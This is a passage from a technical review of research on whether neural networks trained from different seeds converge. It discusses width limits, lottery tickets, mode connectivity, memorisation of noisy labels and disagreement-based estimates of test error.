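The researchers compared random samples of 128 filters, so the number of filters compared did not grow with the width of the layer. If they had compared whole layers, the canonical correlations would all have reached 1 once there were as many independent units as images.

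Suppose the process spreads its variance evenly over 512 directions. Two samples of 128 units then span two random 128-dimensional subspaces of that space. Their average squared canonical correlation is 128/512, or 0.25, so a typical correlation is around 0.5, whatever the network's width. The distance would go to zero only if the variance were spread over at most 128 directions.

In the control with untrained networks, distances fell only slightly with width, which fits this calculation. The small fall may come from the earlier layers, whose kernels also become more alike with width and which supply the inputs to the layer the researchers compared.

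The Gaussian-process argument correctly describes the untrained networks but can't explain the much larger effect of width after training. With a fixed sample of 128 filters, the distance can fall either because the trained units in wide layers concentrate on fewer directions, or because the populations the samples come from differ less between seeds, which is the averaging argument.

Measuring the distance between two non-overlapping samples of 128 filters from the same wide network would help separate the effect of sampling from that of the seed. If this distance were as large as the distance between samples from different copies, sampling alone would account for the remaining distance, and the seed would contribute almost nothing. The widest networks had enough filters in this layer for 28 such samples.

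### Do wide networks contain the same lucky subnetwork?

The other explanation, based on the lottery ticket hypothesis, is that a wider network is more likely to contain a subnetwork with lucky starting weights, and that different copies of the network contain the same one.

An artificial task provides good evidence for the first claim. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) describes a network with 100 hidden units that learned to compute the parity of 5 of its 50 input bits. Each hidden unit started with connections to only two bits. After training, the researchers kept the five units with the largest weights, reset their weights to the starting values and trained them alone. This small network learned quickly, while most networks of the same size with fresh random weights did not.

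Width helps because a wider network is more likely to have at least one lucky unit, meaning a unit whose two connections both lead to relevant bits. By a rough calculation, each unit has a 10/1,225 chance of being lucky, or about 0.8%. A network with 100 units therefore has only a 56% chance of having at least one, so some copies have one and others don't. With 1,000 units, the chance rises to 99.97%.

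The calculation also suggests a better version of the second claim: wide copies can each contain every kind of useful unit in nearly the same proportions, without sharing one particular subnetwork. A network with 1,000 units has about 8 lucky ones, give or take 3, while a network with 10,000 has about 82, give or take 9. The relative variation shrinks as 1/√N, as in the averaging argument.

Repeated training runs do not seem to find a single shared winning ticket, the subnetwork that remains after pruning. Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, trained and pruned each network design five times from each of five sets of starting weights. The tickets shared about as many connections as random selections of the same size would, even when they came from the same starting weights. The overlap exceeded chance only when the researchers removed some of the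 randomness from training.

Comparing positions is a poor test for networks with different starting weights, because the same subnetwork could occupy different units. Grosse and Backes also compared outputs, which reordering leaves unchanged, and found no two tickets with identical outputs. This rules out exact reorderings but not near-copies, whose outputs would differ slightly. The result for networks with the same starting weights is stronger, because their units begin in the same places. It shows that one network has many tickets and that training noise partly determines which one pruning finds.

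The ticket also depends on how one prunes. *Considering Layerwise Importance in the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023) reports an experiment that removed all randomness from training and varied only the measure of weight importance. The resulting tickets for ResNet18, each with about 3.5% of the network's connections, had only 9.34% of those connections in common. This overlap is more than chance would produce, but the tickets were far from identical.

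Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, provide the most favourable evidence for shared tickets. They trained two full networks from different seeds and paired each unit in one with a unit in the other so that the activations matched as closely as possible. They then moved the connections in the first network's ticket to the paired units and trained the second network with only those connections.

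Reordering the ticket worked better than using it unchanged on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and it helped more when the ticket had fewer connections. On CIFAR-10, the researchers varied the width of ResNet20 up to sixteenfold and found that the units were paired more accurately in wider networks. Networks with different seeds can therefore use much the same pattern of connections once their units are put in matching order.

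However, neither the transferred ticket nor the original worked well from the raw starting weights; both needed weights from a later point in training. For these networks, something early in training, beyond luck at initialisation, makes the subnetwork useful. The transferred tickets also led to a much wider variety of functions than the original ticket did when retrained from its own starting weights, so sharing a pattern of connections doesn't make two networks converge to the same solution.

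### Agreement on data seen once

The best test of the third limit is *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023). They trained networks of many widths with µP, mostly using each training example only once to remove the effects of memorising a fixed training set. If networks of practical widths are close to the limit, making them wider should hardly change them.

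The width needed for this depended on the task:

| Task | Training | Width at which behaviour became nearly constant |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million small images | one pass | about 128 channels |
| ImageNet, photographs | four passes, with heavy augmentation | about 512 channels |
| Wikitext-103, predicting masked words | one pass | about 4,000 units |

Wide networks agreed on individual test images and masked words, as well as on average loss. They gave the correct answer nearly the same score throughout training. The gap to the widest network shrank steadily as width increased, as did the gap between each width and the next. Comparing average losses alone would not establish this agreement, because two networks could have equal losses while making different mistakes.

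Wide networks also had similar hidden layers. After training on CIFAR-5m, the activations across a layer's units were no longer normally distributed, so training had moved the networks away from the untrained limit, but the distribution had almost the same shape at every large width. As width increased, the CKA between a network's kernel and the widest network's kernel rose towards 1. The attention tables of Transformers, which determine how much each word draws on each other word, also converged.

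Agreement between widths is an indirect test of the seed's influence. It is convincing for predictions, since networks of different widths can't have the same starting weights. Agreement between kernels is weaker evidence, because Vyas and colleagues averaged the kernels over seeds for some comparisons, which hides differences between individual networks. The averaged networks also saw the data in the same order, so these comparisons leave out any variation that a different order might add.

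The effect of width depends on the choice of scaling. Vyas and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 under two scalings, set up to behave identically at width 128. Under the scaling that leads to the NTK limit, wider networks trained more slowly and their kernels matched the labels less well. Under µP, the other scaling, wider networks trained slightly faster and approached their limit at smaller widths. Whether wide networks agree therefore depends on the family of networks and how they are trained, as well as on width.

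On the harder tasks, the networks followed a common curve at first and then departed from it, with the narrowest departing earliest. In theory, this happens because the effect of a small difference in the kernel accumulates during training. Suppose that a network learns some pattern at rate k, so that a fraction exp(−kt) of it remains unlearned after time t, and that k is 1 in the infinite-width limit but 0.9 in a narrow network. The narrow network's remaining error is about 11% larger than the limit's at t = 1 and 2.7 times as large at t = 10.

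The simple theory of the deviations, which predicts that they shrink as 1/N, also fails by late training. Vyas and colleagues found that the losses on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 followed power laws in the width, but the exponents depended on the task and were far from 1. They also caution that their results apply to a fixed training time. Networks that are made wider and trained longer at the same time, as large models are, do not necessarily get closer to the limit.

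Training repeatedly on the same data weakens the agreement, especially when the labels are noisy, so these experiments can't establish how width affects memorising networks.

### Why many narrow networks don't add up to a wide one

Vyas and colleagues found that a single wide network did better than the averaged outputs of a large group of narrow ones. Averaging should remove random errors, so this result suggests that narrow networks also differ from wide ones in other ways.

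The effect of finite width has two parts, variance and bias. The variance is the part that differs between seeds, and averaging networks removes it. With ResNets on ImageNet, the first three networks gave most of the benefit of averaging. The bias is the difference that remains between the average and the infinite-width network, and it has the same direction in every narrow copy. In single-pass experiments, the bias was much larger than the variance at narrow widths, and harder tasks increased the bias.

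Bias arises because each layer transforms the random errors of the layer before it. As a simplified example, suppose a kernel entry in the second layer is the square of the corresponding entry k in the first, and k is 1 at infinite width. In narrow networks, k is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Its average is still 1, but the average of its square is (0.25 + 2.25)/2 = 1.25. Averaging over more seeds estimates this 1.25 more precisely but does not bring it closer to 1. In networks 25 times as wide, the errors are a fifth as large, so k is 0.9 or 1.1 and the average square is 1.01. The shift falls from 0.25 to 0.01, in inverse proportion to width.

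Vyas and colleagues compared the kernels of narrow and wide networks that learned a quadratic function with their features nearly fixed. The narrow networks learned individual directions about as fast as the wide ones, but the directions were different, so more of the target function lay along those that the network learns slowly. The final kernels of ResNets trained on CIFAR-5m showed the same pattern.

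A bias shared by all networks of the same width could also explain why most networks in Kornblith and colleagues' width experiment were more similar to others of their own width than to the widest ones. This explanation is plausible but untested in their setting, where networks didn't use µP and trained for many passes over CIFAR-10.

### Matching individual units

The averaging argument implies that whole layers will be similar, but it supports a weaker claim about individual units. If two wide networks hold different samples from one population of units, a unit in one network should have a close counterpart somewhere in the same layer of the other. Reordering the units could then bring the two sets of weights close together.

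Researchers usually test this by mixing the weights of two networks and measuring the loss. The loss barrier between weights θ_a and θ_b is

B = max over λ from 0 to 1 of [L(λθ_a + (1 − λ)θ_b) − λL(θ_a) − (1 − λ)L(θ_b)]

where L is the loss. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity: every mixture along the straight line between them works about as well as the networks themselves. Two copies of the same network with their units in different orders usually fail this test. After one restores the order, they pass trivially.

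In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that when two sufficiently wide networks are trained from different seeds, the neurons of one can be reordered so that the loss doesn't rise along the straight line between their weights. A year later, Ainsworth and colleagues published methods for finding this order, known as Git Re-Basin, and removed the rise in loss, or barrier, between two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that the method needed very wide networks, at 32 times the normal width for ResNet-20 and 4 times for VGG-16.

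So much width is necessary because adding units reduces the distance between their weight vectors only slowly when each unit has many weights. If N points are spread over a d-dimensional cube, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is roughly proportional to N^(−1/d), so halving that distance takes 2^d times as many points. In three dimensions, that means 8 times as many. A first-layer filter for colour images has 27 weights, and if filters filled all 27 dimensions evenly, halving the distance would take about 134 million times as many filters.

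Matching the units of two networks can only succeed if the trained units' weights occupy few dimensions. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) develops this idea using optimal transport, the study of how to move one set of points onto another with the least total distance. It proves that if two networks with one hidden layer are wide enough and are trained independently in the mean-field regime with small enough steps, they very probably have linear mode connectivity after reordering, up to a small error in the loss. For deeper networks, the proofs assume that the units' weights are independent, which is true at the start of training but has not been shown to hold afterwards. In experiments with handwritten digits, the dimension of the trained weights was correlated with how well the networks connected.

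Two networks need much less width for their kernels to agree than for their individual units to match. The error in a kernel entry shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the width, whatever the dimension of the weights. Two networks can therefore have almost the same kernel while many of their units lack a close counterpart. This may be why Li and colleagues found in 2015 that some units had good partners in another network and others had none.

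### Mixing weights without matching

Linear connectivity may not show that units match. Ito and colleagues averaged the weights of very wide networks from different seeds without reordering their units. At 16 times the normal width, the averaged VGG-11 was only 1.3 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the original networks. For ResNet-20 at 32 times the normal width, the drop was 2.7 points. Randomly reordering the units before averaging also had little effect on accuracy.

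With reordering, the losses were 7.0 and 5.1 points. These figures show that reordering isn't necessary, but not that it's harmful, because each comes from three pairs of networks and the results vary a lot.

The averaged network works because it contains both originals side by side. Let z_a and z_b be the activations of the two networks in one layer, and W_a and W_b their weights for the next. Suppose that the averaged network's activations are (z_a + z_b)/2. Its next layer then computes

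(W_a + W_b)/2 · (z_a + z_b)/2 = (W_a z_a + W_b z_b + W_a z_b + W_b z_a)/4

The first two terms are what the original networks compute. The last two apply one network's weights to the other's activations. In wide networks with strong weight decay, each network's weights respond to only a few of the many available directions, and the other network's activations mostly lie elsewhere. The mixed terms are then close to zero, and what remains is a scaled sum of the two networks. (The ReLU must also act separately on the two parts, which Ito and colleagues found to be roughly true.)

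Each layer halves the sum, so after 11 layers the scores are 2,048 times smaller than the sum of the original ones. This doesn't change which class has the highest score, but it makes the network's predictions far too uncertain. The loss barrier disappeared only after Ito and colleagues rescaled the scores. When they weakened the weight decay, so that the weights used more directions, the averaging stopped working.

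Mixing two networks' weights can thus succeed because the networks have the same units, or because their units are so different that they don't interfere. The second case is nearly the opposite of convergence. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing the units themselves.

Even when two networks learn the same features, their starting weights normally determine which unit learns which feature. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, study how to remove this remaining effect of the seed. They make the units of a layer permanently different from one another, for instance by fixing some of their weights at the same values in every run. Each unit may then take the same role whatever the seed. If so, one can combine networks without reordering their units.

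Whether this succeeds depends on the data. Suppose one unit has no connection to the first input, but the second input is always a tenth of the first. That unit can still respond to the first input by giving the second a weight of 10, whereas an unrestricted unit would need a weight of about 1. Training favours small weights, so the unrestricted unit will tend to learn the feature in every run. If the two inputs were always equal, either unit could learn the feature with weights of about the same size, and the starting weights would again determine which one did.

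## Whether width makes memorising networks agree

In the infinite-width limit with learned features, the trained function depends on the data and not on the seed. This holds whether the labels are true or random, so very wide networks that fit the same random labels should also agree on new images.

Attri and Guth's twenty networks made very different predictions on test images after memorising the same random labels, although they had four times the base width and used µP, the scaling that leads to this limit. A simple model suggests that the seed stops mattering only at a far greater width for random labels than for true ones, which would reconcile this result with the limit.

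### How random labels amplify differences between seeds

When a very wide network's features stay fixed, training it amounts to kernel regression. If the network's outputs start at zero, its prediction for a new image x is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y

Here K is the table of kernel entries between training images, y is the list of their labels, and k(x) lists the kernel entries between x and each training image. The vector K⁻¹y contains one weight for each training image. The prediction multiplies each weight by that image's similarity to x and adds up the results.

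In a finite network, the kernel entries contain errors that differ from seed to seed. An error e in k(x) changes the prediction by eᵀK⁻¹y, and a small error E in K changes it by about −k(x)ᵀK⁻¹EK⁻¹y. Both expressions contain K⁻¹y, so the longer this vector is, the more the errors change the prediction.

Suppose there are two training images, and K has eigenvalues 10 and 0.1. Multiplying by K⁻¹ divides the part of y along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. If y has length 1 and lies along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 10, K⁻¹y has length 0.1. If y is instead spread equally over both eigenvectors, its two parts of 0.71 become 0.071 and 7.1, and K⁻¹y has length 7.1. The same random error then has about 70 times the effect.

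A factor of 70 is probably too high, because the errors in a real kernel are not equally large in all directions. Each kernel entry is an average of products of activations, and along a weak eigenvector the activations vary little, so their average varies little too. One can calculate the net effect exactly for a network with N hidden units whose random weights stay fixed, if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero and training fits n labels exactly with the smallest possible output weights. The variance of a prediction between seeds is then

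s(x)² · yᵀK⁻¹y / (N − n − 1)

where s(x)² is the part of x's kernel entry with itself that the training images cannot account for. In the example, yᵀK⁻¹y is 0.1 for the first set of labels and 5.05 for the second. At equal width, predictions for the second set vary about 7 times as much. To bring their variance down to that of the first set, N − n − 1 has to be about 50 times as large.

The variance falls to zero for any labels as N grows, as the infinite-width limit implies. It rises sharply as N approaches n, this model's interpolation threshold.

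### True labels, random labels and the kernel

The argument requires true labels to lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, and random labels to be spread more evenly. The second requirement holds if the random labels are independent with mean zero and equal variance. Their squared component along each eigenvector is then the same on average, because every eigenvector has length 1. With 50,000 images, the top 100 eigenvectors account for an average of 0.2% of a random labelling's squared length.

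For true labels, Vyas and colleagues calculated the share of the task that the first k eigenvectors account for. The faster this share rises with k, the faster the training loss falls. They didn't do this calculation for random labels, but training speed gives indirect evidence that random labels lie more along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. Attri and Guth's networks needed about three times as many epochs to fit random labels as true ones.

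Slow learning also delays the disagreement. After training time t, kernel regression has fitted only a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of the labels' component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. At t = 1 in the example, it has fitted the strong component almost completely but only about 10% of the weak one. The vector that multiplies the kernel errors then has length 0.7, compared with 7.1 at the end of training. Networks should therefore disagree more as they memorise. An experiment in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) fits this prediction. Twenty ResNet-10 networks trained on the same images, with the same 20% of labels randomised, developed increasingly different class boundaries as they fitted the randomised labels.

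We can only infer from this model that random labels make wide networks more dependent on their seeds, but other theoretical work directly supports a link between label noise and seed dependence. Adlam and Pennington analyse a simplified network whose predictions have the same form, k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, with a small constant added to the diagonal of K. One part of the variance of these predictions depends jointly on the label noise, the training inputs and the starting weights, and this part grows without limit at the interpolation threshold. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020) reports that averaging ten such networks, trained on the same data with different random first layers, suppressed the peak in the variance due to label noise. Averaging over seeds can only remove what differs between them, so much of the noise's effect near the threshold must depend on the seed.

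Width may also help by making the smallest eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel larger. *TPV* (2025) studies how much a network's predictions change when its training labels receive fresh noise. The change depends on a weighted sum of the reciprocals of these eigenvalues. Extra parameters keep the eigenvalues away from zero, and in experiments with MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100, the effect of the noise fell as the networks got wider.

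*Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (2022) finds the opposite trend in a network with a random first layer, where the variance due to label noise rises steadily with width. But in its theoretical model, the number of examples grows much faster than the number of units, so the network can never fit all the noise, and extra units let it fit more. So width seems to increase the effect of noise while a network is too small to memorise, and to reduce it once the network is large enough. Both works vary the noise rather than the seed, so they support the mechanism but don't measure agreement between copies.

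The kernel argument's main weakness is that it assumes fixed features. Networks that learn features can change their kernel to suit the labels, even random ones, and several studies found that late layers group images by their memorised labels. Random labels could then lie along eigenvectors of the final kernel that have large eigenvalues. The seeds' effects would have to build up earlier, while the kernel was still changing, which the formula doesn't describe.

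### Training repeatedly on noisy data

Besides their single-pass experiments, Vyas and colleagues trained networks for many passes over two smaller datasets drawn from CIFAR-5m. They again separated the variance, which averaging over seeds removes, from the bias, which remains.

| Training set | On training images | On test images |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 images | bias and variance stay above zero at the largest widths | bias and variance approach zero |
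| 50,000 images, half the labels noisy | large bias and variance at large widths | single networks differ markedly across widths, with much more variance than without noise |

The lack of convergence on training images matters little for agreement. Training loss was almost zero at every width, and Vyas and colleagues compared it on a logarithmic scale. Two networks with losses this small can differ by a factor of ten and still give practically the same answers. On test images, the networks trained on 200,000 images did converge as width increased, so repeating the data does not by itself prevent wide networks from converging.

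Noisy labels could plausibly explain the larger variance in the second experiment, and the kernel argument predicts such an effect. But the noisy dataset was also a quarter of the size, which could have increased the variance. Training on 50,000 images without noise would separate the two causes.

With noisy labels, some averages of narrower networks also did better on test images than averages of wider ones. This may be because wide networks fit more of the noise in the same way, which would suggest that they partly agree on what they memorise. Or the averages may have included too few networks to remove all the variance.

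### Agreement across widths with some wrong labels

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, varied both width and label noise and directly measured agreement between seeds. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, with a width parameter k between 1 and 64, where 64 is the standard width. They trained one set of networks on clean labels and another with 20% of the labels wrong, using the same wrong labels for every network.

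To compare two networks, they picked three training images at random and took the plane through them, where each point is a mixture of the three images. They recorded the share of 2,500 points on the plane that both networks put in the same class, and averaged this share over 500 planes. This test is stricter than measuring agreement on ordinary test images. In a separate comparison with clean labels, ResNet-18 networks agreed on about 96% of test images but only 84% of points on the planes.

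With noisy labels, agreement was high for narrow networks, broke down near k = 10, and was high again for wide ones. The breakdown occurred near the interpolation threshold, where the planes also split into many small class regions that differed from run to run. Networks trained on clean labels showed a smaller dip. According to the supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, changing only the order of the training data produced the same pattern, so networks near the threshold are sensitive to data order as well as to their starting weights.

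Narrow and wide networks agreed for different reasons. At k = 4, the networks had not fitted the wrong labels, so there was little to make their predictions differ. At k = 10, they had fitted most of the correct labels and some of the wrong ones, and the mislabelled images they had fitted lay very close to a class boundary. At k = 64, they had fitted almost all the wrong labels, and the mislabelled images lay well inside their class regions. The wide networks had therefore memorised thousands of the same wrong labels and still agreed with one another.

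This is good evidence that width can make networks agree even when they memorise. However, four fifths of the labels were true, and most of the agreement may come from what the networks learned from those labels.

Umar and colleagues also trained very large copies on the same noisy labels, and these agreed closely in their last hidden layers but not in their outputs. This is compatible with Somepalli and colleagues' result, because Umar and colleagues compared the output scores, whereas Somepalli and colleagues counted only the top class, which often stays the same when the scores differ. The kernel argument offers a reason why hidden layers can agree better than outputs. When the labels are noisy, a small difference between two kernels becomes a larger difference in the outputs.

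### Fully random labels

No published study appears to have measured agreement between networks trained from different seeds at several widths with fully random labels. Attri and Guth trained networks at eight widths, from a sixteenth of the base width to eight times it, but only once per setting. Their comparison of twenty networks covers only one width.

*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Cheng and Spiegel trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with fully random labels, at fifteen widths with eight seeds each, and kept the labels the same for every seed. They also gave the test images random labels, so the best possible prediction was a probability of 10% for each class, which has a loss of ln 10, or 2.303. The average test loss of single networks peaked near the interpolation threshold, reaching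 8.659 at one of the widths there, and fell again in wider networks.

With random test labels, a network's loss depends on how confident it is, since its predictions can't be better than chance. The fall in loss therefore means that wider networks were less confident, at least on average, but it doesn't show that they predicted the same classes.

Cheng and Spiegel also averaged the probabilities of up to 16 ordinarily trained networks. This lowered the peak but didn't remove it, so the networks must have differed. A peak could remain even if the networks made their mistakes independently. If 16 fully confident networks each guess independently among ten classes, there is a 19% chance (0.9¹⁶) that none of them picks the test label, and each such case adds a very large loss.

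The kernel model suggests that widening memorising networks could make them less confident without making them agree. Suppose that all images are completely dissimilar, as random-pixel images nearly are after centring, and that the labels are +1 and −1. The entries of k(x) are then zero for any new image, so the infinite-width prediction is also zero. In a finite network, the formula gives a variance between seeds of n/(N − n − 1). A typical output on a new image is about as large as a training label when there are twice as many units as images, and about a third as large when there are eleven times as many. At both widths, the sign of the output depends entirely on the seed.

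In this case, widening the networks brings their scores together because the scores all approach zero, while their top classes agree no more often than chance. Attri and Guth's random-pixel networks behaved like the narrower networks, making confident but nearly independent guesses. Photographs do resemble each other, so the infinite-width prediction for them is not zero, and sufficiently wide networks should agree on the top class too. The model doesn't show how wide a real network would have to be. Attri and Guth's networks had 1,024 units in the last hidden layer for 50,000 images, which would be far too few in the model, but their earlier layers also learned.

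### An experiment that could settle the question

Some of the data needed may already exist. Cheng and Spiegel saved the test-set probabilities from their training runs, including runs on fully random labels with 16 seeds at each of 18 widths. Comparing these predictions in pairs would show how much the networks agree at each width, without further training. But the networks didn't use µP, so a lack of agreement could come from how they were scaled.

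A full experiment would train at least ten µP networks at each combination of width and share of random labels (for example 0%, 20%, 50% and 100%). Networks with the same combination would be given the same random labels. All the networks would train to the same loss, because a fixed number of epochs would leave some labels less well fitted than others. The researchers would measure agreement on unseen images by top class and by the full probabilities, and compare both results with the agreement between independent guessers of equal confidence. They would also compare the hidden layers, using a measure calibrated for width.

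If the kernel argument is right, the output scores should become more similar with width at every noise level, but networks trained on noisier labels should have to be wider to reach the same similarity. The hidden layers should converge before the scores do. With fully random labels, top-class agreement should rise above chance only once the differences between seeds are smaller than the prediction the networks share. If the hidden layers converged but the scores for random labels stayed equally far apart at every width, the fixed-kernel explanation would be wrong, and the cause would more likely be how the features change during training.

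## Whether similar solutions mean better generalisation

In the 2018 width sweep, Morcos and colleagues found that the networks most similar to each other were also the most accurate, with a correlation of −0.96 between test accuracy and CCA distance across pairs of networks. Because they had computed the distances on training images, they suggested that one could predict test accuracy without a validation set by training several copies of a network and measuring the distances between them. They also proposed exploring whether pushing networks towards similar solutions during training would improve them.

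Greater width raised both accuracy and similarity, so the two would correlate strongly across the sweep even if, among networks of the same width, the more similar pairs were no more accurate. Width alone might have been as good a predictor of accuracy as similarity was.

A partial correlation estimates how much of a correlation remains after removing the effect of a third quantity. For distance d, accuracy a and width w, it is

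(r_da − r_dw · r_aw) / √((1 − r_dw²)(1 − r_aw²))

where r_da is the correlation between distance and accuracy, and so on. Suppose that width has a correlation of −0.98 with distance and 0.98 with accuracy. The partial correlation is then 0.01, so similarity adds nothing to what width already predicts. If the two correlations are −0.95 and 0.95 instead, the partial correlation is −0.59, and similarity adds a good deal. Both cases are compatible with the published −0.96.

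Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, applied this kind of correction to a property of single networks, the effective number of directions in the final representation. Across 52 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, the correlation between this number and accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.67 after controlling for the number of weights. Correcting for size can therefore strengthen a relationship as well as weaken it, and the only way to find out which is to do the calculation.

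CCA distance wouldn't be a practical predictor of accuracy even if it were corrected for width. People who compare networks usually also change the learning rate, the data or the architecture, so a given distance would have to correspond to the same accuracy whichever they changed.

### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

Comparing networks' outputs on new images gives better evidence for a link between agreement and accuracy. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and settings until they fitted the training data almost perfectly. They then counted how often the two networks chose different classes for test images, which requires no labels. If both networks have a test error of 10%, they can disagree on between 0% and 20% of the images. The measured disagreement rate was close to the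 test error.

Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that two networks trained on separate datasets disagree on test images about as often as each one misclassifies them. Jiang and colleagues found that this also roughly holds when both networks have the same training images and differ only in their starting weights or the order of the data. This is surprising because one would expect such networks to share many of their mistakes and therefore disagree less.

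Disagreement also tracked small changes in test error as the researchers varied settings such as width, depth and batch size. The share of variation it accounted for (R²) was generally above 0.85. But some of the networks used data augmentation and others didn't, and within either group R² was around 0.7. Part of the overall correlation therefore came from the difference between the two groups. Width caused the same kind of problem in the 2018 sweep, but here much of the relationship remained within each group.

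### Why calibration makes disagreement equal error

Jiang and colleagues prove that the equality follows if the runs, taken together, are calibrated. Imagine training a very large number of copies, and let p_k(x) be the share of them that choose class k for image x. These shares are calibrated if, among all the images for which p_k(x) = q, a fraction q really belongs to class k. The argument compares the probability that two runs agree with the probability that one run is correct:

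1. Take the images for which p_k(x) = q. Two independent runs both choose class k for such an image with probability q · q = q².
2. By calibration, a fraction q of these images belongs to class k. A run chooses class k for them with probability q. The probability that an image belongs to class k and that the run says so is therefore also q².
3. Averaging over all values of q and adding up the classes gives the agreement rate in the first case and the accuracy in the second. The two are equal, so the disagreement rate equals the error rate.

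For example, suppose that for each of 100 pictures, 80% of the runs choose "cat" and 20% choose "dog". Two runs disagree on a picture with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If the runs are calibrated, 80 of the pictures show cats and 20 show dogs. An average run then gets 16 cats and 16 dogs wrong, so its error rate is also 32%. If only 60 of the pictures showed cats, the average run would get 12 cats and 32 dogs wrong, an error rate of 44%, but the disagreement rate would still be 32%.

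The proof doesn't require the networks to be accurate. Memorising networks that guess evenly among ten classes disagree on 90% of test images and are wrong on 90%, so they satisfy the equality too.

Jiang and colleagues tested the explanation on ResNet18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 100 networks for each source of variation. They measure calibration error by adding up the deviations from perfect calibration across classes, and prove that expected disagreement and expected error can't differ by more than this calibration error.

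| What differs between runs | Test error | Disagreement | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 0.044 |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 0.049 |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.098 |
| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 0.101 |

When the runs shared their training images, disagreement was about three percentage points lower than the error. The calibration error was about twice as large as when they did not share them, which would be expected if many runs made the same mistakes because of the shared images.

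### Where the estimate fails

The proof relies on the runs being calibrated, but Jiang and colleagues don't explain why they should be. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that this makes the method circular. To know whether disagreement gives the right error on a new dataset, one must check calibration on that dataset, which requires the labels the method was supposed to do without.

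Calibration on familiar data may not carry over to other data. Kirsch and Gal found that groups of networks become less calibrated as their members disagree more, even on data like the training set. Disagreement is therefore least reliable as an estimate of error where a warning would be most useful. Kirsch and Gal's simpler proof shows that the expected disagreement equals the error implied by the combined model's own probabilities, so a single network calibrated in this sense would estimate error as well as a group does.

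Jiang and colleagues trained networks on images in one of four styles (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on all four, with the same seven classes in each style. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement was close to the test error for most combinations of training and test style. The two were not close for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or for networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

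The theorem is also about averages over many runs, whereas the practical method uses two. Jiang and colleagues found that two runs usually came close to the average even though a group of two is badly calibrated, and they leave the reason largely unexplained.

The equality between disagreement and test error should also fail at extreme width. In the infinite-width limit with learned features, every seed produces the same function, so disagreement between seeds trained on the same data falls to zero, while test error stays above zero unless the task is perfectly learnable from the data. Jiang and colleagues varied width and still found a close match, so their networks were presumably far from this limit.

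These results don't support predicting accuracy from the similarity of hidden layers on training images. The theorem concerns the classes that networks assign to new images. If every copy fits the training images, the copies agree on all of them, however badly they generalise.

### Learning rates and clusters of solutions

In another experiment, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, using different starting weights and learning rates. They measured the distance between the eighth layers of every pair of networks. The networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to their learning rates, and one cluster was very different from the other four.

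All 200 networks had similar training losses, and many had similar test accuracies. Networks can therefore perform about equally well with clearly different representations. The clusters also matched groups found in an earlier study of how robust these networks are to deleting filters, so they are unlikely to be an artefact of CCA.

Differences in learning rate can make it harder to predict accuracy from similarity. If two networks trained with different learning rates are far apart, the distance may reflect the learning rates rather than a difference in how well the networks generalise. The experiment doesn't rule out a relationship between similarity and accuracy at a fixed learning rate, because it wasn't designed to test for one.

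### Near-identical outputs from different representations

Nielsen and colleagues proved that models with nearly equal output probabilities can have very different representations, as in the example of classes around a circle. They also measured this effect in constructed pairs of models, which they made more confident by lengthening the label vectors. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations never exceeded 0.001.

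If each input in the data has only one label, two models can both get arbitrarily close to zero training loss even when no linear map relates their representations. Low training loss therefore can't explain why two runs are similar.

To look for the same effect in trained networks, Nielsen and colleagues trained ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a final representation of two numbers per image, so that they could plot it. The trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one network, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55.

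This experiment shows that networks can perform similarly with different representations, but it doesn't meet the theorem's condition that their outputs be nearly equal. The divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which means that, on a geometric average, each gave the labels it favoured about three times as much probability as the other did.

The problem is also worse in two dimensions than in an ordinary classifier. On a circle, each class has only two neighbours, so their order matters. In nine dimensions, ten classes can all be equally far apart, and swapping any of them amounts to a rotation, which most similarity measures ignore.

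The guarantee for Nielsen and colleagues' stricter output distance doesn't help here. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of M-dimensional representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 1 means no similarity. With two dimensions, the bound is useful only for ε below 0.25, but the distance between the two CIFAR-10 networks was about 1.55.

### Representations that generalisation leaves free

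In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) ask whether good generalisation restricts a hidden layer. They study linear networks with one hidden layer, for which they can describe every solution exactly.

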